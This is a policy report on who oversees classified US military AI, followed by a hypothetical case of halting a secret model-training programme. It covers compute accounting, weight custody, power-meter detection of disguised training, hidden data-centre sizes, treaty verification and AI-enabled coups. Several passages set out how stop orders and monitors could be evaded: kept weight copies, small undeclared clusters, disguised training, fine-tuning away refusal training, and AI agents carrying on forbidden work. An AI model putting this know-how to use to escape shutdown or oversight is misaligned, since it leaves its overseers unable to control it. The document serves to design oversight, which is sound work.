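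## Who oversees classified AI work today

The order to remove Claude did not stop the Pentagon's other AI work, which continues under rules that the executive branch mostly writes for itself. The president or the Secretary of Defense could stop any military AI project at any time. Congress could stop one by refusing to fund it, if members knew enough about the project to write the ban. No court or independent body approves a military AI system before the Pentagon uses it, and the auditors who examine this work can only recommend changes.

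### The rules that Trump replaced

In October 2024 President Joe Biden set out a policy on military and intelligence AI in the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25). A companion framework banned some uses outright. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or remove humans from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Agencies also had to inventory their high-impact AI uses each year, which would have given an overseer a list to start from.

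These prohibitions have almost certainly lapsed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the phrase very likely covers it, because officials wrote the framework to carry out NSM-25. Agencies are also unlikely to have kept the old list as internal policy, because Trump told them to bring their policies into line with his.

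Some of what the framework prohibited, such as tracking people for lawful speech, may still breach the Constitution or a statute, but officials no longer have the framework's short list of prohibitions, which they could check without a lawyer. The list in Trump's memorandum is shorter. It forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", although such surveillance was already forbidden. The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that agencies got little information on how to protect people's rights.

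Later documents may address part of that complaint. Trump gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, and to issue a classified annex. The annex could contain strict limits, but most of the employees who might notice a breach would not have read them.

Hegseth set the Pentagon's priorities in his January 2026 AI strategy, which called for an "AI first" fighting force. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he gave the department's central AI office 30 days to define measures of how fast its main projects were putting AI into use, and told it to report on those measures at least monthly. In a speech that January, he said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what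 people intend. An official who pauses a project to investigate a problem may therefore do badly on the measures her superiors see most often.

The Pentagon has still added some binding rules. Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer who ran the removal of Claude, issued an instruction on software development that took effect on 8 September. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Teams must also record which models and versions they used to write or test software. Contractors had no such records when they tried to find the code Claude had contributed.

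### Autonomous weapons

The most specific rules cover weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued these rules as Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and the Pentagon revised them in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the directive requires a senior review in addition to the ordinary weapons review. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must all approve a covered weapon before formal development. Before the armed forces can field it, the first two must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. Any one of these officials can therefore hold up a weapon by withholding approval.

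The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days after a waiver, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The notice must describe the specific weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. The committees get no such notice when a special access programme ends.

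Outsiders do not know whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. When Breaking Defense examined the revised directive in 2023, official wording implied that no weapon had yet needed the review, either because none had met the criteria or because every one that did had received a waiver. Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the department still largely unwilling to discuss how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

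Trump's June memorandum ordered that the directive be updated by 3 September and reviewed every year after that. No updated text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is the best available guide. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if it fielded weapons faster, tested them less or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026).

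Rewriting the directive could also reduce what Congress hears, because the duty to notify the committees applies to waivers. If a new version exempted a whole class of weapons from the senior review, the deputy secretary would not need to sign a waiver for those weapons, and the committees would get no notice.

The directive also leaves out much of the AI work described in the previous section, because software that finds possible targets for a person to approve is not an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software between detecting a target and striking it as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update. The wider definition would bring systems like Maven under review by three very senior officials, who could not examine every software change closely.

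On 30 September Hegseth ordered officials to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* compares his plan with section 917 of the Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027, which would authorise a similar command with its own budget line and authority to run operational tests. A separate budget line would make the spending easier for Congress to find and cut. Letting the command test the weapons it wants to use is riskier, because it would have a reason to avoid unfavourable results that would delay its plans. The House bill had no matching provision, so section 917 may not become law.

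### Who could order a stop

The people with the clearest power to end a classified AI project are mostly the ones responsible for speeding such projects up.

| Who | How they could stop a project | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| President | Order any agency to end it | Can reverse the order in secret |
| Secretary or deputy secretary of defence | Order any part of the Pentagon to end it | No authority over the CIA |
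| Officials on the senior weapons review | Withhold approval before development or fielding | Covers autonomous weapons only, and the deputy secretary can waive it |
| Pentagon chief information officer | Order a product off the department's systems | Relies on units and contractors to find and remove it |
| Head of an intelligence agency | End the agency's own project | Another agency may run a similar one |
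| Congress | Pass a funding bar | Must know of the project and get the bar into law |
| Supplier | Refuse a new contract or new versions | Usually cannot switch off a model on a classified network |

The Department of Homeland Security goes further than most agencies in putting in writing who can stop an AI use. Its AI policy covers its intelligence offices and national security systems. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the revised policy expressly allows the department's chief AI officer and certain other officials to require the retirement of AI uses that break its rules. The same officer can also waive those rules, including outright prohibitions, if she documents the reasons and the exception is consistent with the law and government-wide policy.

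Congress may become more active in 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) records that Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and will control the committees from 3 January. The new chairs could hold hearings and demand documents about particular AI projects. A ban on funding would be much harder to pass against Trump's wishes, because overriding a veto takes about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. By 12 November Democrats had won at least 255 House seats and, with allied independents, had at least 55 in the Senate.

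### Ten projects out of 378

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, provides the best public evidence on how the Pentagon supervises its AI projects. The auditors examined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its efforts to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets for this work, covering matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. The Pentagon expects staff to follow them, but they are not strict rules.

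GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included tools to recognise targets automatically, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main answers:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the six tenets.
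- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The first answer is the least worrying, because any team that looks for risks in a military system should find some, and a team that reports none may not have looked hard. The third answer matters more for enforcing a stop order, because it is difficult to prove when people stopped using a system nobody was monitoring. But Czyz said some of the projects were at an early stage, so their managers may not have needed to decide on monitoring yet.

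The Pentagon had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and GAO's survey of ten cannot show how common a problem is among them. GAO chose one project from each organisation rather than picking at random, so an organisation with a single AI project counted as much as one with 50. Even in a random sample of ten, six positive answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 26 and 88 per cent. The officials surveyed were also describing their own work.

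A small survey is better at showing that a problem is not extremely rare. If only 5 per cent of all projects had managers who were unsure about monitoring, a random sample of ten would include three or more of them about 1 per cent of the time. The way GAO selected projects weakens that inference too, but finding three by accident would have required an odd selection. The survey does not cover secret projects that managers never reported to the central AI office, because those projects would not be among the 378.

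Only three of the ten authorised posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division were filled in February 2026, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. The council where different parts of the Pentagon discuss these problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that gap, four parts of the Pentagon ran into difficulties the council might have helped with.

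GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, and the Pentagon agreed. It had done neither by 22 October, but only eight days had passed. It has had longer to act on an earlier GAO recommendation to set a timeline for identifying the department's AI workforce. The Pentagon promised in August 2024 to finish part of that work by September 2026, but a year before the deadline it had sent GAO no further information. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on this and another old recommendation.

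### The Super Intelligence Office

The Responsible AI Division was part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which led the Pentagon's AI work. The head of that office reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025. He then began reporting to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, in a change meant to "drive AI adoption", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Michael also holds one of the three votes on whether an autonomous weapon may enter development. Putting one person in charge speeds up decisions, but an employee worried that a project is being rushed has to complain to the office that is rushing it.

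In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) explains that the new term does not mark a technical advance or change existing AI regulations. Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, said its programmes and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted".

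The redesigned CDAO website names fewer officials than the earlier version, which listed the directors of Maven and another data platform, the chief of staff, and deputies for combat, intelligence, policy and administration. By late November the leadership page listed only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andrew Mapes. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer ran the Maven programme and that several other senior posts were vacant. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of Maven.

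A new name and a thinner website are poor evidence that the office is hiding anything, since new managers often reorganise and a list of vacancies is embarrassing to publish. But without the names, a journalist or congressional aide who wants to know whether Claude remains in Maven must first find out whom to ask. The problem predates the redesign. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon complained that the Pentagon "often struggles with too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

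### What suppliers can see and stop

The Pentagon buys its most advanced models from private companies, so a contract could in principle limit how it uses them. In May 2026 the department signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. ExecutiveGov names OpenAI, Google and Oracle among them but does not give the terms of the agreements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the January strategy called for suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, so the agreements probably include similar wording.

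OpenAI may have kept some limits. When it reached its own deal with the Pentagon in February, its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the department had accepted restrictions like those Anthropic wanted. Such restrictions are compatible with "any lawful use" if they only repeat what the law already forbids. Without the contract wording, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI could object to a legal use that it considered dangerous.

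Michael explained the Pentagon's objection to stricter terms at a conference in Washington in March, iTnews reported. He had reviewed older AI contracts covering commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America, and found dozens of restrictions. One, he said, barred staff from using the model to plan an operation that might lead to an explosion. He feared that if somebody broke the terms, the model could "just stop in the middle of an operation".

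Michael did not name the company, but it was presumably Anthropic, which could not shut down a model that the Pentagon had installed. His fear makes more sense if he meant that a model might refuse a request because of its training, or that a company might cancel its contract during a war. Either could endanger troops who relied on the model.

Michael said his concerns grew after an executive at an AI company asked whether its software had been used in a recent military operation. A supplier that cannot see what users type has to ask officials how its software is used, and they can decline to answer. Most of the company's employees are also not cleared to hear the answer.

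Trump's June memorandum turned Michael's objection into policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or substantially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress.

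The government, meanwhile, can now examine its suppliers more closely. In October the Pentagon issued contract templates to enforce Trump's rules on "unbiased" AI. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that officials may ask how a company trained and tested a model and what safeguards it added. If the model's answers seem to break the rules, the company has 15 business days to respond to a written notice. It is unclear how much of this applies to classified work. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that the White House rules behind the templates exempt national security systems but encourage agencies to apply them there anyway.

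The Pentagon has a good argument that elected officials should decide how to fight a war. Michael said he would not let a company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". A company's executives answer to its owners and would see only a small part of any operation. But a supplier's engineers understand the model better than almost anyone in government. If they could see how an agency used it, they would be among the few outsiders able to recognise a forbidden project.

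Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the government depends on AI it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". The Pentagon could not drop Claude quickly. With eight suppliers, the government can drop any one of them and carry on with the same work, which also makes a project harder to stop by withdrawing its supplier.

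### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes secret government even harder to oversee. National security agencies are already a black box because the public cannot see what they do or why. Many AI systems are black boxes too, because even their makers cannot fully explain how they reach a particular answer. When an agency uses such a system in secret, a legislator or inspector with access to the classified information may still be unable to learn why the system identified a certain person as a threat.

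Deeks worries that this will make it harder to establish whether agencies act lawfully and competently, and to hold anyone responsible when they don't. In a 2023 essay for Lawfare, she considered regulating the riskiest national security AI like covert action. The president would have to approve certain uses, and Congress would have to be told about them. That would at least give the committees a list of high-risk projects, but a rule copied from the covert action law would not expressly require notice when a project ended.

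The usual argument against new rules for AI is that existing law already covers it. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians whether a person or a program chooses the target, and a surveillance law applies whether an analyst or a model reads the emails. The Pentagon took this position in its dispute with Anthropic. New rules would also become outdated quickly and might forbid a system that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces.

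This reply is right about what the law prohibits, but Deeks is mainly concerned with whether anyone can find out that an agency has broken it. Investigators can ask an officer who ordered an unlawful strike what she knew and why she acted. If she relied on a model's recommendation, she may truthfully answer that she trusted it, and the investigators then have to find out whether that trust was reasonable. Test results and monitoring records would help a great deal, but GAO's survey suggests that some projects may not have them.

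The opacity of a model is often less of a problem for stop orders than Deeks's argument might suggest. An inspector can use a dated log to prove that a model was still running a week after the deadline, without understanding why it flagged someone. Checking compliance is harder when an order forbids only some uses, for instance by allowing an agency to search for foreign suspects but not for Americans. The log would show only that the model was running, which the order allows, so the inspector would have to read the analysts' requests and the model's answers to see whom the analysts were looking for.

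## Stopping a secret AI development programme

The order to remove Claude concerned finished models that a company had supplied. A government ending a secret project to build a new model would have to deal with the unfinished model and everything that would let somebody finish it elsewhere. No public record describes an order to end such a project, so the case that follows is hypothetical.

Suppose a defence ministry is secretly training a large AI model in a guarded data centre. The training run should take 100 days. On day 60 the head of government orders the whole programme to end. By then a contractor is running part of the computer system, and an intelligence agency has received an early version of the model to test.

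### What the order has to name

An order only to stop training would end one job on one set of computers. The software for a long run saves the model's weights at intervals so work can resume after a fault. If the ministry had kept one save a day, it would have 60 by the time of the order, and the later ones would be usable models. As with the CIA's toxin, the order would need named recipients, deadlines and an official to rule on doubtful cases. It would also have to list the following items, most of which can survive without the others.

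| Item | What the order should require | What might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | End every run, including small trials and jobs waiting to start | A run that someone restarts from a save under a new name |
| Weights and copies | List every save, backup and copy sent elsewhere, then destroy or seal them | A portable drive, or the testing agency's copy |
| Derived models | Include adapted versions and smaller models trained on the original's answers | A small model with much of the original's ability |
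| Data | Seal or delete the training data, including text the model wrote | A ready-made data set for the next project |
| Code | Withdraw the training software and the records of experiments | Methods already in use on another project |
| Running agents | End their sessions, cancel their passwords and list the jobs they started | A scheduled task on another agency's computer |
| Chips | Switch them off, or assign them to named work | Chips moved to a second site |
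| Contractors | Stop work and confirm in writing what subcontractors hold | An automatic backup at a cloud company |
| Staff | Reassign them and ask each one about copies | What they remember |

Derived models are the easiest to miss. Investigators can search for exact copies of a file by its hash, a short code computed from its contents, but changing a single weight changes the hash. A smaller model trained on the original's answers contains none of the original's weights. The order therefore has to define derived models by how they were made, and investigators need the project's records to apply the definition.

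A stop order needs separate instructions for agents, which are programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself. Shutting down the model stops an agent from making new decisions, but it doesn't cancel the agent's passwords or the jobs it has started on other computers. If military commands rely on the model, replacing it could take months, as it did with Claude.

### Two hundred megawatts

Suppose the run needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). That is about 170 times the figure that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. To finish in a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, the computers must do about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run needs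 about 145,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts (kW) for each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site draws about 200 megawatts (MW).

These assumptions fit the H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. It can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and the example assumes that the run achieves 40 per cent of that. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent of the maximum. Under those assumptions, the run needs about 58,000 H100s and 80 MW. Nvidia's later B200 is a little over twice as fast, so the run would need about 26,000 of them and roughly 50 MW, at 2 kW each. Newer chips would reduce both figures further, but a run of this size would still need a large industrial power supply.

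The electricity company would therefore notice if the site closed. But the ministry might not close it, because 145,000 H100s would have cost about $4.5 billion at 2025 prices. If the ministry used the chips to run older models instead, the electricity bill might hardly change.

### Thirteen minutes

The finished model would be much easier to move than the chips used to train it. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, is a 1-terabyte file that fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes. These assumptions matter less than those about the chips. With two bytes per weight the copy takes 27 minutes, and on a connection 100 times slower the original file takes 22 hours. Limiting all of a site's outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second would stretch that to 93 days, but someone could still carry a drive out of the building.

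Halting the training run frees 145,000 chips, and an outsider can partly check that they are free. But the ministry could still use its saved copies of the partly trained model to complete the remaining 40 days of training whenever it liked. Deleting every copy would force it to start again and occupy the chips for the full 100 days, making a restart slower and more visible. Outsiders cannot see a deletion, however, and the ministry could resume training from any copy that was missed.

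A kept copy is also useful as it is. Fine-tuning, or training the model a little further to adapt it to a task, might take 10²³ operations, a five-thousandth of the original run. A hundred H100s could do that in 29 days. Running the model takes even less equipment. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold the whole file with some memory left for the computation. They fill two servers, draw about 22 kW and could serve a small team of analysts in an office that would look much like any other with a computer room.

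### Checking what the chips are doing

Compute accounting compares the work a site has declared with the work its chips could have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, proposes estimating the total from power meters and other sensors. Inspectors would also rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work to check the results. The method resembles the accounting for South Africa's enriched uranium, but a computation leaves no waste to sample years later, so somebody has to measure it at the time.

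A big data centre that has switched to permitted work is a good place to hide a small forbidden job, because even a small percentage error in its account can cover a lot of computation. The 145,000 chips in the example do 5 × 10²⁴ operations a day. If the account is accurate to within 5 per cent (an invented figure), as many as 2.5 × 10²³ operations a day could be missing from it, enough for two of the fine-tuning jobs described above. Moving the permitted work to a smaller site and switching off the remaining chips would reduce the amount of computation that could be hidden.

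Power meters are better at catching a full training run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers an operator who hides training among declared inference (the running of finished models). In the kind of training it studies, chips work in step, which creates a pattern in their power use that a meter outside the chips can detect. In long training runs, the method caught most disguises within a day. The most effective disguise still escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, but it needed 93 per cent more computation to train an equally good model. With that disguise, the hypothetical programme would need about 280,000 chips or take 193 days.

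The same meter would do little to detect the use of a copy of a model that the programme had kept, because running the copy is inference and would look like the work the site had declared.

Tamper-evident logs can show whether anyone has altered records after they were written. In a common design, each entry carries a code computed from its own contents and the previous entry's code. If an inspector general receives the latest code every evening, nobody can alter last week's entries without producing codes that no longer match the ones the inspector general holds. But the entries can be false from the start, as the reports on the bombing of Cambodia were, and the log can omit a computer altogether.

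Baker and colleagues also consider having the chips sign a record of each job, which would make it harder to leave jobs out. They doubt that the security features of current chips are strong enough for this. In 2020, for instance, a graduate student with a laptop broke into an Intel security component that had been certified to a high security level.

### Checking who has the weights

Two parties can share custody of the weights by encrypting the file and dividing the key. If the ministry holds one half and a judge holds the other, neither can open the file alone, and either can make that copy useless by destroying their half. This would suit a copy sealed as evidence, because the ministry couldn't reopen it without the judge.

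Shared custody of the weights has to begin before training. The chips normally need unencrypted weights, so engineers with enough access could copy them during the run. Half a key given to the judge on day 60 would protect only the copies that staff hand over.

Baker and colleagues propose a related arrangement for testing a model without letting the inspectors steal it. Both parties would secure a small group of computers. The inspecting side would supply and guard the machines, while the inspected side would control what information left the building. The test might reveal only whether the model passed.

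Outside inspectors with security clearance could check the number of chips against purchase records and look for hidden rooms or power cables. They could confirm that 145,000 chips were present and switched off, but they would have to rely on the people who had worked there to learn whether anyone had taken a storage drive home the week before.

Staff need a way to report that doesn't reveal who has spoken. Baker and colleagues suggest sending relevant employees on routine visits to an office that the inspecting side secures. If every visit lasts the same amount of time, managers can't tell which employee reported something. In the hypothetical programme, an inspector general could interview everyone within two weeks of the order and ask what copies they had made or seen. Honest employees who knew of no breach could still help, because inspectors could compare their answers with the official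 list of copies. Baker and colleagues are unsure whether such measures would work against a small, loyal team whose members each knew little about the programme as a whole.

### Proposals for states that may cheat

These checks are harder between states, because a government hiding a programme also controls access to the building and the staff. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm both that a state is telling the truth about the large AI projects it declares and that it has no undeclared ones, at known or hidden sites. A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever route is least likely to be detected, so strong checks at known data centres achieve little if nobody can find the hidden ones.

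The paper describes six sets of checks, or layers, that could each work largely independently of the others:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- power meters and similar sensors
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The technical layers still need substantial research. Governments could start the other three fairly quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work.

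All six are meant to detect projects that use thousands of chips over several months. The paper does not claim that they would detect small-scale work, such as running a kept copy of a model. Chip features and data recorders might help detect such work, but whistleblowing probably wouldn't, because so few people need to be involved.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a much stricter treaty. They fear that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents its development. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a five-hundredth of the hypothetical run. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring. The draft also bans using more than 10²³ operations to adapt an older model.

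To enforce these limits, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to these facilities. Scher and colleagues chose that number partly because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level of training. But 16 H100s can also hold the kept copy in the example, and the rule covers only groups more powerful than that, so those two servers could lawfully stay outside the declared facilities.

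The draft is mainly a way to prevent dangerous models from being trained. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once such a model exists, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more intrusive checks. By the time a stop order is issued on day 60, a dangerous model may already exist.

### How large a hidden project could be

The table below applies the assumptions of the hypothetical run to groups of H100s of different sizes. The last column draws on Scher and colleagues and on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to human survival.

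| H100s | Power | Time for the full run | Time to fine-tune a copy | Chance of discovery from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 145 days | 42 minutes | High, though a determined state might hide it |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 4 years | 7 hours | Good if nobody is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 40 years | 3 days | Uncertain |
| 100 | 140 kW | 400 years | 29 days | Low |
| 16 | 22 kW | 2,500 years | 6 months | Very low |

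Large data centres are easier to detect than small ones, largely because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a 10 MW data centre as a fairly small building with an unusually large cooling plant. A 1 MW data centre can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. This was a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

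Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced, public research had traced 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million that a hidden project could obtain. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China.

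A million H100s could finish the hypothetical training run in about two weeks, but they would draw 1.4 gigawatts. A secret project would therefore find it harder to get enough power and buildings than enough chips. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI sites probably did not exist yet.

A state could also divide the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, probably too little for power records to reveal a secret site. The hypothetical run would take 29 such sites. They think it "seems feasible" for a state to secretly supply hundreds of megawatts this way. But chips at different sites exchange data more slowly than chips in one building, and 29 sites need more builders and technicians than one would, any of whom might reveal the programme.

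The size at which a project becomes worrying is also falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the operations needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level each year. If that continued, matching the result of the hypothetical run would take about 16,000 H100s after two years and 5,400 after three, when the whole project would fit on a site of under 10 MW. This is why their draft restricts research on AI methods as well as the use of chips.

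Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. That may be sensible, since progress on detection could be harder. But a secret national programme may not need a hidden building, because a military data centre's location can be public while only a few people know what is being trained there.

### Secrecy, rivals and cost

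Governments have good reasons to be wary of these inspections. A foreign inspector might learn how a military uses AI, or help steal a model. Tests that return only a pass or fail would reduce that risk. An enemy could also use a list of data centres to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

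Fear of rivals is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company might catch up in around six months. An official who dislikes a stop order can argue that the other side surely has a secret programme too. If officials in both countries reason this way, each country will use the other's hidden programme to justify its own. Outside checks are meant to prevent this, but they must convince each country that the other has no small hidden sites, which are the hardest to check for.

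Checking compliance would also cost much more internationally than at home. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each. Adding sensors to existing chips should be cheaper, but precise accounting might require millions of sensors. In the hypothetical programme, the government knows where its chips are and can order its own staff to admit an inspector. Checking one site would cost little compared with the $4.5 billion it has already spent.

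The MIRI draft would also give up the benefits of more capable AI and restrict research, and governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues concede this but think that a few people controlling superhuman AI would be far more dangerous to freedom. Someone who doubts that such AI is near will think these drawbacks too great. The case for narrower checks, such as counting chips or interviewing staff, doesn't depend on superhuman AI being near.

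### Fewer people who could refuse

Several of these checks rely on a project's staff, and AI may reduce the number needed. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical papers for three models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each person again had a one per cent chance of reporting a breach, the chance that nobody reported it would be about 6 per cent for a team of 287 and about 90 per cent for a team of ten.

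Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could seize power using AI systems that are better than the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons and planning strategy. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators currently depend on soldiers and civil servants. A leader whose AI systems could do that work would no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse.

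The same reasoning applies to a stop order. To restart the hypothetical run today, a disobedient official would need engineers, a site operator and someone to pay for the electricity. Any of them could refuse or ask awkward questions. If AI agents did most of this work, the official would have to persuade far fewer people, and the agents would carry on unless they had been trained or instructed not to.

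Even if AI does all the engineering, Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, including managers and the workers who build and maintain data centres. Those workers would make it harder to hide a new building. They would be less help in detecting a secret programme at an existing site, because a technician who replaces a cooling fan has no reason to know which model the chips are running.

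AI systems could also refuse forbidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to reject such tasks and try to report them. Someone could remove that training, but then at least one more person would know about the breach. The safeguard is weak against anyone who has kept a copy of the weights, because they may be able to remove it by fine-tuning, which takes little equipment. Davidson and colleagues want audits for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a system serve a particular person. Auditors with access to an AI engineer could use similar audits to check whether it ignores stop orders.

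A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust the AI with enormous power and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. An official secretly continuing a forbidden programme would have a milder version of this problem, because she couldn't ask outside experts to check what her AI agents were doing. That might deter a cautious official, but a reckless one would go ahead with less supervision than the original programme had.

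Human staff have also been a less reliable check than the argument may imply, since people who knew of the false Cambodia reports and the CIA's toxin kept quiet for years. Although staff often failed as a check, they exposed several of the programmes now public, and automation would remove that check.

AI could also help inspectors. Baker and colleagues describe AI auditors that could examine secret code and data, report a short result and then have their memories erased, which is impossible with human inspectors. Someone must still give the auditor access. A government could therefore require two named people, one from outside the programme, to approve every large training run, however much of the other work it automated. Restarting work after a stop order would then require approval from someone who doesn't work for the person seeking the restart.
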